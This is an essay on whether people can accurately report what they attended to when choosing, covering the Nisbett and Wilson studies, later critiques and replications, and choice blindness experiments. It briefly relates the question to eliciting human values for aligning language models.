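# Can people report what they attend to when they choose?

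## What a report about one's own attention claims, and what it can be checked against

An introspective report is what a person says about their own thinking, feeling or choosing. Social scientists have long relied on such reports, asking people why they like a detergent or a political candidate, took a job, moved house or divorced. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people answer these questions fluently but may have little or no direct access to the mental processes they describe. Psychologists have debated this ever since. The debate is now relevant to building AI systems, because *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes interviewing members of the public about what they attend to when they choose, and using their answers to shape how language models behave.

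Suppose a tenant, Judith, has to choose between two flats. The first costs £950 a month, is 25 minutes from her work and faces a wall. The second costs £1,100, is 40 minutes away and gets sun until mid-afternoon. The flats differ in rent, commute and light, which are called the attributes of the choice. Judith takes the second flat. When a friend asks why, she says she paid attention to the light and that light mattered most.

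### Four things "I paid attention to the light" can mean

Judith may mean that she looked at the light, that she thought about it, or that it affected her choice, so that she would not have chosen the same flat with a darker living room. Or she may mean that anyone choosing a home should pay attention to light. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false.

Suppose a woman says she attended to daylight when she chose her flat. She may only have looked at the window. The listing opened with a large photograph of the bay window, and she looked at it for half a minute while wondering whether her bookcase would fit beneath it. She took the flat because the bookcase would fit, and she doesn't care about daylight. Or she may only have thought about the light. She rented the flat over the telephone without seeing a picture, the agent called it bright, and she thought about that on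 the bus home, but she signed because the lease could start on Monday.

Light can also affect Judith's choice without her looking at it or thinking about it. At the viewing she looked at and thought about only the kitchen cupboards, while the sun behind her made the room feel larger and put her in a good mood. On a grey afternoon she would have taken the other flat, yet she would shrug if asked about daylight. Finally, having grown up in a basement, she may sincerely believe that people should care about daylight at home, even though this time she sorted the listings by starting date and took the first one.

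People don't separate these meanings in ordinary speech, and a listener usually cannot tell which one Judith means. She may not know herself. The difference matters for checking her answer, because a record of her eye movements is evidence of what she looked at, but not of whether daylight is worth caring about.

### Reporting a thought and reporting a cause

When Judith says "I thought, I could read in here without a lamp", she reports something that went through her mind, and when she says "That is why I took it", she reports what produced her choice. Nisbett and Wilson called the first kind of report one of content and the second one of process, and they were sceptical of reports of process. They accepted that people have a good deal of private knowledge of content. They wrote that a person "knows the focus of his attention at any given point in time", along with current sensations and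 much personal history, and knows their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does.

People easily mistake a mental result for the process that produced it. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson claimed to know exactly how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that he still could not say how the uncle's name had come to him. He had mistaken an intermediate result for the process of recall. Judith does something similar if she says that the sun on the floor reminded her of her grandmother's kitchen and that this settled her choice. The memory is content, which she is in a good position to report, but saying that it settled her choice is a claim about a cause.

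If Judith says that light counted in her choice of flat, she is claiming, as with any claim about weight, that she might have chosen differently had the light been different. She can't observe that in any single moment of experience, but knowing where her attention went can help her judge it. If she never opened the page with the travel times, she can rule them out, whereas an outsider might assume that any tenant would weigh them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged this advantage but added that this knowledge can also mislead, because something vivid to the chooser may have had no influence.

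*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to Nisbett and Wilson, argues that sceptics mistake the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself, and then fault people for not reporting those causes. Judith might know that she chose a flat by asking which was brighter, but not that three weeks of rain had made her care so much about brightness. On this view, not knowing about the rain's effect doesn't undermine her report of how she decided. The argument depends on whether she can observe the deciding step, as the reply supposes, or has to work it out afterwards as anyone else would.

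### Confabulation, lying and forgetting

If Judith works out her reason afterwards, only by guessing what makes people like flats, she confabulates. Psychologists who study choice use "confabulation" to mean a sincere explanation of one's own choice or behaviour that does not rest on knowledge of its causes. The word's clinical sense is older. The medical reference work StatPearls defines confabulation as a disorder in which a patient produces a false memory with no intention to deceive, and gives "honest lying" as a common description. The sense used in studies of choice requires neither illness nor false memory. Judith may remember both viewings correctly, down to the colour of the doors, and still not know what made her choose as she did.

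A person who lies about why she made a choice believes that the reason she gives is false. If Judith took the flat because a man she likes lives downstairs, knows it, and tells her friend it was the light, she is lying. She might instead forget, so that she knew in March what had decided her but by November can only say that she does not remember. People who forget do not always say so. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with delay, because people would fill in factors that seem plausible. A listener may be unable to tell these cases apart, since a liar, a confabulator and someone who knows her reason and reports it truthfully may all say "the light" in the same tone of voice.

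A confabulated report can also be correct. A tenant who guesses that light decided her choice, because light often decides such choices, will often be right. Nisbett and Wilson held that even correct reports about higher mental processes come about in this way. That claim may be far too strong, but accuracy alone still does not show that a person knows why she chose.

A fluent report about one's own attention is not necessarily accurate. Bortolotti (2018), in *Stranger than fiction*, points out that people who confabulate lack the information they would need to explain themselves accurately, so they usually can't admit ignorance or give a better explanation. She argues that confabulating can even benefit them by supporting their sense of themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. Researchers can therefore expect ready answers even from people who don't know what they attended to.

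### Four checks

We can check Judith's report against four kinds of evidence: the weights shown in her choices, her gaze, a comparison with an observer, and her later behaviour.

Researchers estimate weights by fitting a statistical model to a person's choices. In the simplest model, each flat gets a score between 0 and 1 on each attribute, and its value is the weighted sum

value = (w_rent × rent) + (w_commute × commute) + (w_light × light),

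where the weights add up to 1. Say the dark flat scores 0.8 on rent, 0.7 on commute and 0.2 on light, and the bright one 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. By moving to the bright flat Judith gains 0.7 on light and loses 0.3 on each of the others, so she should take it whenever 0.7 × w_light exceeds 0.3 × (1 − w_light), that is, whenever the weight on light is above 0.3. Her choice is therefore compatible with weights of 0.60 for rent, 0.08 for commute and 0.32 for light. Rent would then have counted nearly twice as much as light, and she would still have chosen the bright flat, by 0.62 to 0.60.

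A single choice of flat cannot settle whether light mattered most. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices between options with nine attributes, because their simulations had shown that so many were needed. A fitted weight (how much an attribute counted according to the model) can show which attributes a person's choices followed, but not whether the person thought about them, and its accuracy depends on the model. Morris and colleagues assumed in their models, for instance, that a person's weights stay the same throughout and that attributes do not interact. If bright flats are nearly always on high floors, it is also hard to tell from a fitted model whether a person likes light or height.

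An eye tracker gives the most direct evidence of what a person looked at. It records dwell time, which is how long the eyes rest on a piece of information. If it shows that Judith never looked at the travel times, it is hard to believe that she compared them. But it cannot show that the information she looked at longest affected her choice.

An observer comparison tests whether people describe their own choosing better than an outsider with the same visible evidence. Nisbett and Wilson counted a report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than one an observer could give from a general description of the situation and the response. Morris and colleagues gave their observers more information. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices, had to say how the participant had made them, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Such a comparison can show that the chooser knows something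 the observer does not, but it cannot show that she knows it by introspection, since Judith may remember other flats she has turned down. If the two are equally accurate, there is no need to assume privileged access, but it isn't ruled out, because two people can reach the same answer by different routes. Deciding who was more accurate always requires another measure, usually the fitted weights.

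Later behaviour, meaning what Judith does the next time she moves, can show whether her statement predicts her choices. It cannot show what happened the first time, because she may have changed since then, or telling everyone that she cares about light may have led her to look for south-facing windows.

### What makes a question about awareness fair

When report and behaviour don't match, either measure could be at fault. Sher and Winkielman (2014) note that studies comparing what influences people with what they say influences them are only as compelling as their measures of what people say. The most useful standard for these measures comes from *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014), a review that found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences play a large part in decisions. Newell and Shanks argued that many experiments had concluded that people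 were unaware after questioning them poorly, and they set four conditions for a fair test.

A report is reliable, in their sense, if factors that did not influence the choice, such as a wish to please the experimenter or to look good, do not influence the report either. If an architect who loves large windows asks her, Judith has a reason to say "the light" that she did not have when she signed the lease.

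Relevance means that the question should target only information that bears on the choice. Newell and Shanks illustrate an irrelevant question with a case close to Judith's. Someone sees one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and picks Thursday's. A researcher could find that the day predicts her choice and that she denies the day influenced her, but it would be silly to call her unconsciously influenced by Thursday. The day affected at most the order in which she compared the apartments, and she is right to explain her choice by the apartments. Newell and Shanks make the same point about remote causes. A diner who says she ordered spinach because she believes it is healthy has explained her order, even if she has forgotten that her mother taught her this.

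The wording of a question can also lead people to report the wrong thing. "How important is light?" asks for Judith's opinion about homes in general, whereas "How much did light count when you chose between these two?" is about her own choice. Newell and Shanks suspect that people in judgment experiments often confuse the two. Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues, in *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, find a lack of validity among the ten most common methods of measuring importance, and propose that different methods capture different dimensions of it. Even a well-worded question about weights fails if Judith used none, for example because she took the first flat that reminded her of one she had loved.

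Immediacy means asking people during the choice, if asking does not influence it, or as soon afterwards as possible. It is hard to ask during the choice without influencing it. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, object that asking people to report while they decide may push them into a conscious strategy they would not otherwise have used. Newell and Shanks cite an experiment in which people did equally well with and without such questions. McLaren and colleagues answer that equal performance does not prove that people were thinking in the same way. If the agent stops Judith in each room to ask what she is attending to, she may say "light" and then begin to compare rooms by light because she has just mentioned it.

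Sensitivity means asking people under the best conditions for remembering, with the same cues they had during the choice. Judith should have both listings in front of her again or, better still, stand in the rooms. An empty box in an online form a month later is a poor test of what she knows. But good cues carry a risk. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) argue in *Better tests of consciousness are needed* that people who pick out their own way of deciding from a set of descriptions may be responding to an implicit memory of a strategy that was never conscious. Knowing afterwards what influenced a decision, they say, does not show that the knowledge was conscious, or affected the decision, at the time. They would rather interrupt people at irregular intervals and ask what is in their awareness, which meets the demand for immediacy but is open to the objection from McLaren and colleagues.

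The four conditions protect against wrongly concluding that people don't know what they attended to. They are much less useful for detecting confabulation, because someone can answer a fair question promptly, with both listings in front of them, and still be guessing.

### Three ways to read a value statement

A values card is a short text with a title, a summary and a list of what a person finds meaningful to attend to in a certain kind of choice. A language model drafts the card from an interview with the person, who is then asked whether it expresses their value.

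Judith's card might be titled "Daylight at home" and list mornings when the sun reaches the table and corners where a visitor would want to sit and read. Klingefjord and colleagues call such items constitutive attentional policies, meaning criteria that a person attends to when choosing and regards as part of living well, not just as useful for making the choice. In their example, a person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, which is merely useful, but cares about the intimacy it allows.

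Judith's card says that she chooses flats by daylight, and this can be read in three ways. On the history reading, it describes what guided her past choices, and it is false if she picked her last three flats on rent. On the disposition reading, it describes what will guide her later choices, so her past choices are at most a clue to whether it is true, and her next choice tests it. On the commitment reading, Judith commits herself to choosing by daylight. Taking a cheap, dark flat next year would then break her commitment without showing that she never made it, just as with a promise. It is disputed whether a card that is wrong about her past choices can still be defended on this reading.

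Klingefjord and colleagues' wording fits all three. Their interviews ask about past choices, which suggests a history. They define attentional policies in the present tense, as criteria "that a person pays attention to when making a choice", which suggests a habit that covers future choices as well as past ones. They also require that the person regard attending to these things as part of living well, and want the card to name something she would "uphold, honor, or cherish", which sounds more like a commitment. Judith can agree with every line of her card without deciding whether she is agreeing to a history, a habit or a commitment. A researcher who then compares the card with her old leases has chosen the first reading for her.

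## Asking people why they chose: the Nisbett and Wilson experiments and their critics

Nisbett and Wilson thought that when a friend asks Judith why she took the bright flat, she considers what would normally lead someone to take such a flat and gives the most plausible answer. She and her friend both assume that she can look back at her decision and describe it, and to her it feels like remembering. But a stranger who had read the two listings could work out an answer in the same way.

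In their 1977 article, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people's explanations of their choices, even correct ones, come from theories about causes that they already hold, not from a memory of what went on in their minds. They give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, and used his private knowledge only to check that his six worst enemies weren't in the room.

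People take many of these theories from their culture, such as the idea that flowers please the woman who receives them. They draw others from experience, such as a golfer's belief that a bad round makes him grouchy. Where they have no ready theory, they accept a cause that seems to resemble its effect. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people apply these theories even in cases where something else was the cause, but they did not think that most of the theories are false.

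### Influences people missed and influences they imagined

Social psychologists of the period often explained their results by supposing that participants had reasoned in a certain way, but participants did not remember any such reasoning. In 1970 Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a dummy pill to take before bed, telling some that it would make them alert and speed up their hearts, and others that it would relax them. People who expected to feel alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, presumably because they attributed their restlessness to the pill rather than to their worries. People who expected to relax took 42% longer. When the experimenters asked why their sleep had changed, participants mentioned an exam that had gone well or a problem with a girlfriend that was clearing up. They insisted they had forgotten about the pill as soon as they took it.

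The participants may have been right about that, in which case the psychologists had misdescribed their reasoning. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, suspected that Nisbett and Wilson's thesis served to protect a favoured theory from this evidence. Nisbett and Wilson could answer that, whatever the participants were thinking, what the experimenters said about the pill must have made the difference between the groups, and nobody mentioned it.

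For their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson chose everyday judgments and made sure that people knew the relevant influence was present. In the best-known one, they posed as market researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident while testing whether the smell of clothes affects how people judge them. The 378 people who judged four different nightgowns also tended to prefer those on the right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look at things from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen them all.

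In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had picked to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when the experimenter asked for a detergent. Across eight such cases, the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% of responses. Nearly all the students could still recall almost all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenter suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had.

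Some of the students' own explanations were probably right. If one student in ten says "Tide" without having learned the word pair, and two in ten say it after learning it, then half of those who learned the pair and said "Tide" would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may be the real reason. To allow for this, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students the word pair had really influenced for each expected answer, and compared that with the number who reported an influence. For some answers nobody reported one, and for another the number who did was 244% of the estimate. But these totals don't show whether the students who reported an influence were the ones the pair had influenced.

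People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. Students watched one of two interviews with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and rigid and intolerant in the other, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm interview found these traits attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students who saw the cold interview said these traits had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated the traits.

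Participants also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it had made the scene more moving. In another study, some people watched a documentary film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Their ratings of the film were no lower than those of people who watched in quiet, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

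These studies don't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and they admitted that their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that readers may have sensed what the experimenter wanted to hear. Nor did they rule out that people might do better if interrupted in the middle of a decision, told to watch their own thinking or coached in doing so. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, points out that his own method does all of these things, using a beep to interrupt people. He argues that the 1977 evidence supports only the narrower conclusion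 that people have little ability to report accurately on some, or even many, of their mental processes.

### Comparing participants with outsiders

Even if people give wrong reasons, they may not take them from shared theories. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows (1977) tested whether they do by comparing participants with people who had no private knowledge to draw on.

Nisbett and Bellows gave women a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, and varied five details. Four were each either included in the file or left out: that she was attractive, that she had superb academic results, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant. They used every combination of these details so that they could separate the effect of each.

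Each reader then rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed. She also said, on a seven-point scale, how much particular details had raised or lowered each rating. Nisbett and Bellows calculated the actual effect of a detail by taking the average rating among readers who had read it and subtracting the average among those who had not. If readers who knew about the coffee rated their liking for the applicant 5.0 on average and the rest rated it 4.5, the coffee had added half a point. They also asked observers who had read no file how knowing such a detail about someone would affect their opinion of her.

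For each rating, they then calculated the correlation between the reported and actual effects of the details. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
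| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but observers who had seen no file did just as well, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people know that good academic results make someone seem clever. On the other three ratings, readers' reports were almost unrelated to what had influenced them, and observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Bellows had chosen these ratings because earlier research had found surprising influences on them, such as the tendency to think better of someone you expect to meet.

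Each of these correlations compares only five pairs of averages, so one unusual detail could change it a lot. But if readers had been consulting private memories, it would be an odd coincidence for them to agree with observers on all four ratings. The readers also did no better than the observers, even though these observers had far less information than those of Morris and colleagues.

### What the critics objected to

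Averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made Anna like the applicant two points more and had no effect on Ben. Anna says it made no difference, and Ben says it lowered his opinion by a point. On average, the coffee raised liking by one point, but the average report was a drop of half a point. As a group they are wrong even about the direction of the effect, yet their reports correctly indicate that the coffee affected Anna's opinion more favorably than Ben's.

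Smith and Miller reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows' data by comparing each reader's reports with her own ratings. According to MacCoun (1983), who reviewed the dispute in *In Search of Introspection*, they found small but significant correlations. Readers who said that a detail had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes. A simpler explanation is that a reader who liked the applicant for some other reason knows that she rated the applicant highly, and may infer that the coffee can't have put her off. This would produce the same correlation without any insight into how she had judged.

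Smith and Miller, among others, also objected that each reader saw only one version of the file. The experimenters themselves could calculate the effect of the coffee only by comparing readers who knew about it with readers who did not. Nisbett and Ross (1980) answered that ordinary life works the same way. We meet a warm teacher or a cold one, never the same man in both versions. They added that someone who judges many versions may learn what influences her by watching her own answers, as an outsider could. Judith rented one flat and cannot compare it with the same flat in the dark, but a tenant who has viewed forty flats may notice that she keeps going back to the bright ones, and she can report this accurately whether or not she has introspected.

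A more basic objection was that no result could refute Nisbett and Wilson's thesis, because a wrong report could be put down to the person's lack of access to the cause and a correct one to a theory that happened to fit. Smith and Miller thought the distinction between content and process had the same problem, because a sceptic can always reclassify an accurate report as a report of content. Peter White (1980), in *Limitations on Verbal Reports of Internal Events*, added that any process breaks down into smaller processes, so it is unclear what people supposedly cannot access.

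This complaint is only partly fair. Nisbett and Bellows predicted which ratings people would report on accurately, and they measured plausibility by observers' guesses, without checking whether the reports were correct. If readers had been clearly more accurate than observers about their liking ratings, the prediction would have failed. However, Nisbett and Wilson made their account harder to refute by attributing any advantage a person has over an observer to her private knowledge of content, such as knowing that she has always loathed strangers who slap her on the back. We can therefore test whether people explain themselves more accurately than outsiders do, but we can hardly ever show that they do so by observing their own mental processes. This limit is usually acceptable to someone collecting reports, because she needs the reports to be accurate, however people arrive at them.

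In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner argued that treating similar answers from participants and observers as evidence that participants lack access confounds the test. They also warned that the way an experimenter asks afterwards can suggest an answer. Their objection to the comparison is strongest where both groups are right, as with intelligence, because participants might know from experience what observers only guess. It is weaker where both groups make the same mistakes, because there is no accuracy to explain.

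### Did the shoppers misreport their decision?

The stocking study has become the standard example of people not knowing why they chose, but *Telling Just What We Know* disputes that reading. It objects that sceptics ask people for causes and confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a choice.

On this view, suppose a shopper feels each pair in turn and the last one seems sheerest. If she says she chose it because it was sheer, she may be describing her decision correctly, as far as she could follow it. Position had already affected how the stockings seemed to her, so she had no more reason to mention it than Newell and Shanks' apartment-hunter had to mention Thursday.

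This is a good defence of the shoppers' first answers, but it is less convincing for the answers they gave when the interviewer asked about position. They could have said they didn't know, but almost all of them denied that position had influenced them. Some may have been right, since a quarter of shoppers would have picked the right-most pair if position had made no difference, but position did influence a good many of them.

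The defence also does not help anyone who wants to use the answers. All four pairs were equally sheer, so a manufacturer who responded to "because it was sheer" by making sheerer stockings would be acting on a difference that did not exist. The shopper's answer is useful for learning what she noticed or thought she noticed, but not for predicting what she will buy when the stockings are in a different order.

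### Attempts to repeat the results

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, described Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet knew of no research programme that continued its work. Most earlier attempts to repeat or refute its findings had each participant make many judgments, so that the researchers could compare a person's reports with the influences on that person's judgments. Johansson, Hall and colleagues took up the question by secretly swapping the options that people had chosen.

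White asked participants to rate how much they liked 32 fictitious people and to say how much each piece of information had affected their ratings. Some gave these reports straight after each rating, others a week after the last one. If people remember something of how they judged, those who reported straight away should be more accurate. White found that they were, on three of five traits, and that the advantage disappeared when he pooled participants' data as Nisbett and his colleagues had done. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports a reanalysis of his data and a redesigned experiment with 51 undergraduates, neither of which supported the idea that memory of the judgment makes reports more accurate. MacCoun asked some of his participants to pay careful attention while judging 32 people and others to think aloud. Participants'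 reports were accurate to a significant degree, but not significantly more so in these groups than among people given no special instructions.

Wright and Rip (1981) found more support for introspection. They had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges that differed on five attributes. Each person then rated how desirable they had found the features of a college when ranking, and estimated the same for the other two members of the family. MacCoun reports that people described their own rankings significantly more accurately than their relatives did, even though the relatives knew them well and had done the same task. In a follow-up, however, people were less accurate if the researchers had led them to rely heavily on attributes that students usually ignore. Nisbett and Wilson would expect this, since a theory about how people choose colleges would leave those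 attributes out.

Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women said how much each of these had mattered. Their answers differed greatly from the weights that Weiss and Brown calculated from the diaries, and other people, asked to guess, gave almost the same answers as the women. MacCoun could not say why this result was so different from Wright and Rip's. One plausible reason is that Wright and Rip's colleges came with a short list of attributes, all shown at once, whereas anyone explaining two months of moods has to decide which influences to consider.

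Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated a version of the Nisbett and Bellows experiment with 96 business students. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would, and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. Each student then rated her and said how much the coffee, the accident and her academic record had affected the ratings. The correlation between reported and actual effects was 0.25, which was not significant, among students who had formed an impression, and 0.97 among those who had memorised the file.

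The memorisers do not seem to have had better insight. The two groups' reports were similar (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably held the same theories. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that someone forming an impression draws conclusions from each detail as she reads, then keeps the conclusions and loses track of the details. Someone who has only memorised the file judges at the end by applying her theories about what such facts imply about a person. Her report is accurate because it comes from the same theories as her judgment. These correlations compare group averages across only twelve effects, so they do not show how accurate any one student was. If the explanation is right, though, Judith would be less able to say why she chose a flat after falling for it while walking round than after noting the facts about both flats and deciding at her kitchen table.

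Beauvois and Cambon also describe two studies of reported attention with opposite results. In one, teachers evaluated a pupil after seeing the pupil's answers to a questionnaire about whether people explain events by their own actions. Teachers who said they had paid no attention to the answers showed the strongest bias in favour of pupils who gave such explanations, and those who said they had relied heavily on the answers showed none. In the other, business executives judged job applicants with a similar questionnaire, and the ones swayed by the answers were those who said they had considered them.

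### What to expect from a plain "why did you choose that?"

People's explanations of their choices are most likely to be correct when the real influence was obvious, when most people would expect it to matter, and when there were few other plausible reasons. Nisbett and Wilson thought people are also fairly accurate when they have learned explicit rules and get regular feedback on how they apply them, as university admissions officers and car mechanics do. An admissions officer who says she gave most weight to examination results is probably right, though she may just be repeating the rule she learned.

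When people are asked directly why they chose something, they are most often wrong about influences that don't look like reasons. Judith may have preferred the bright flat because she saw it straight after a damp basement, or because the agent had a pleasant voice. She may have liked the landlord because he did not ask about her salary, but people rarely mention things that did not happen. They also look for causes as large as the effects. The insomniacs whom Storms and Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness, and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette before bed. Delay makes these errors worse. Ericsson and Simon, who defended verbal reports in the 1980s, also trusted retrospective reports most when people gave them immediately.

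A practitioner can look for signs in the answer itself that it may be unreliable. The reason may apply just as well to the option the person turned down, as sheerness did to all four pairs of stockings. Or the answer may be one that anyone could give, such as "I liked the people", with no detail about this party or these people. If Judith instead mentions the hour when the sun reached the kitchen table, she has at least drawn on her own memory, although the detail does not prove that the sun decided her choice. The practitioner can learn little from her confidence. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel certain whenever the possible causes are few, striking and plausible, whether or not they had any effect.

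Direct questions about a suspected influence are also unreliable, because people sometimes accept influences that had no effect and deny ones that did. When several researchers explained their theories to participants, the participants replied that many people probably reasoned that way but that they themselves did not, which is no evidence of whether they did.

Nisbett and Wilson recommended getting a comparison before the interview, by asking people what weights they expect to use before they see the options, or what weights they think an average person uses. Someone interviewing Judith could also give both listings to a colleague and have him write down why a tenant would choose the bright flat. If Judith's answer matches his, she may still be right, but the interviewer has not yet learned anything that the listings could not have shown. It is also better to ask for reasons after the choice.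 Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that thinking about reasons can disrupt people's feelings, because the reasons that come to mind are those that are easy to recall and sound plausible. If Judith has to justify her preference while she is still deciding, she may end up choosing the flat that is easier to defend.

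## Asking people to explain a choice they did not make: choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could show that shoppers as a group were wrong about the effect of position, but they couldn't prove that any particular shopper's explanation was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) solved this problem by asking people to choose between two options, secretly handing them the one they had turned down, and asking why they had chosen it. A person's answer cannot be the reason she chose that option, because she didn't choose it. Johansson and colleagues called people's failure to notice the swap choice blindness.

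### The face experiment

The 120 participants believed the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each looked at 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. They knew the experimenter would sometimes ask for their reasons, but not when. The experimenter asked six times, and had swapped the photographs on three of those occasions (the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs).

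The experimenter swapped the photographs with a card trick, having hidden a copy of each one behind the other. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid her the card hidden behind the one she had chosen, which showed the face she had rejected. The sleeve of the experimenter's moving arm covered the photograph she had chosen. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the card and explained her choice.

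Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, others had five, and the rest had as long as they liked. There were also two sets of pairs. Independent raters scored how similar the two faces in each pair were, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), and the average was 5.7 for one set and 3.4 for the other.

Johansson and colleagues counted a swap as detected at the time if the participant gave any sign that something had gone wrong. Afterwards they interviewed everyone, starting with vague questions such as what they thought of the experiment, and explained the trick only at the end. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed could sort through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. The most generous count included people who also picked out unswapped photographs.

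Participants detected 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. They detected more with unlimited time, but no more with five seconds than with two, and the similarity of the faces made no difference overall. Even participants who had both unlimited time and the less similar faces detected no more than 27% at the time. These rates are somewhat inflated, because a person who catches one swap starts looking for others. The rate fell when Johansson and colleagues excluded all trials after a person's first detection.

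People miss swaps even when they look at the pictures. In an earlier computer version with men's faces, an eye tracker confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both while choosing and while giving their reasons, but they still detected only 37% of the swaps. People also overestimate how well they would do. In the card experiment, 84% of the participants who had noticed nothing thought they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

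### Reasons for real and swapped choices

Most people who were handed the wrong photograph explained the choice without apparent difficulty. Some mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as her smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them as emotional, detailed and confident as the others. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of cases.

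In 2006 Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences in the wording. They collected explanations from 80 more people, sometimes only recording the answer and sometimes nodding and prompting the person to talk for up to a minute. After removing swaps that people had noticed and a few bad recordings, they compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones. They counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose", pauses, laughter, verb tenses and words that research on lying had linked to deceit.

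Only two measures differed, both in the longer answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones. For positive adjectives, the figures were 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, and neither was large enough to be convincing given how many comparisons Johansson and colleagues had made. The method could detect differences, since it found more than twenty between men's and women's explanations. Johansson and colleagues acknowledged that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, but they had expected huge ones.

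A listener therefore can't tell from the wording of a reason whether the speaker made the choice she is explaining. It is harder to say what this implies about ordinary explanations. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues mentioned a radical reading, in which people normally make up their reasons and a truthful report is the exception that needs proof. But people who remember their reasons and people who invent them are both looking at a photograph and naming things they like about it, such as the eyes or hair. Their explanations would sound alike even if the remembered reasons were entirely true.

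### Jam, tea, money and morals

People may find faces unusually hard to describe, so Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tried the same thing with food. They set up a stand in a Swedish supermarket, posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea, and recruited 180 shoppers. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas. They chose a favourite from each pair, then tried it again and explained the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. By turning both jars over, the experimenters could give grapefruit jam to a shopper who had just chosen cinnamon-apple. They switched one pair per shopper, either the jams or the teas.

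About 14% of shoppers objected to the swap at once. Hall and colleagues also counted shoppers who later said they had noticed, and those who only remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time, which brought the total to about a third. Even for the least similar pairs, such as mango tea and a tea that smelled of Pernod, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. Those who missed the swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers who had received the right sample.

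In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 100 people made financial choices and detected at most 37% of the swaps. Of the explanations given by those who didn't notice a swap, 20% implied that their preferences had changed significantly, while 62% were consistent with their initial preferences. So someone can fail to object to the wrong option and still describe what she originally wanted.

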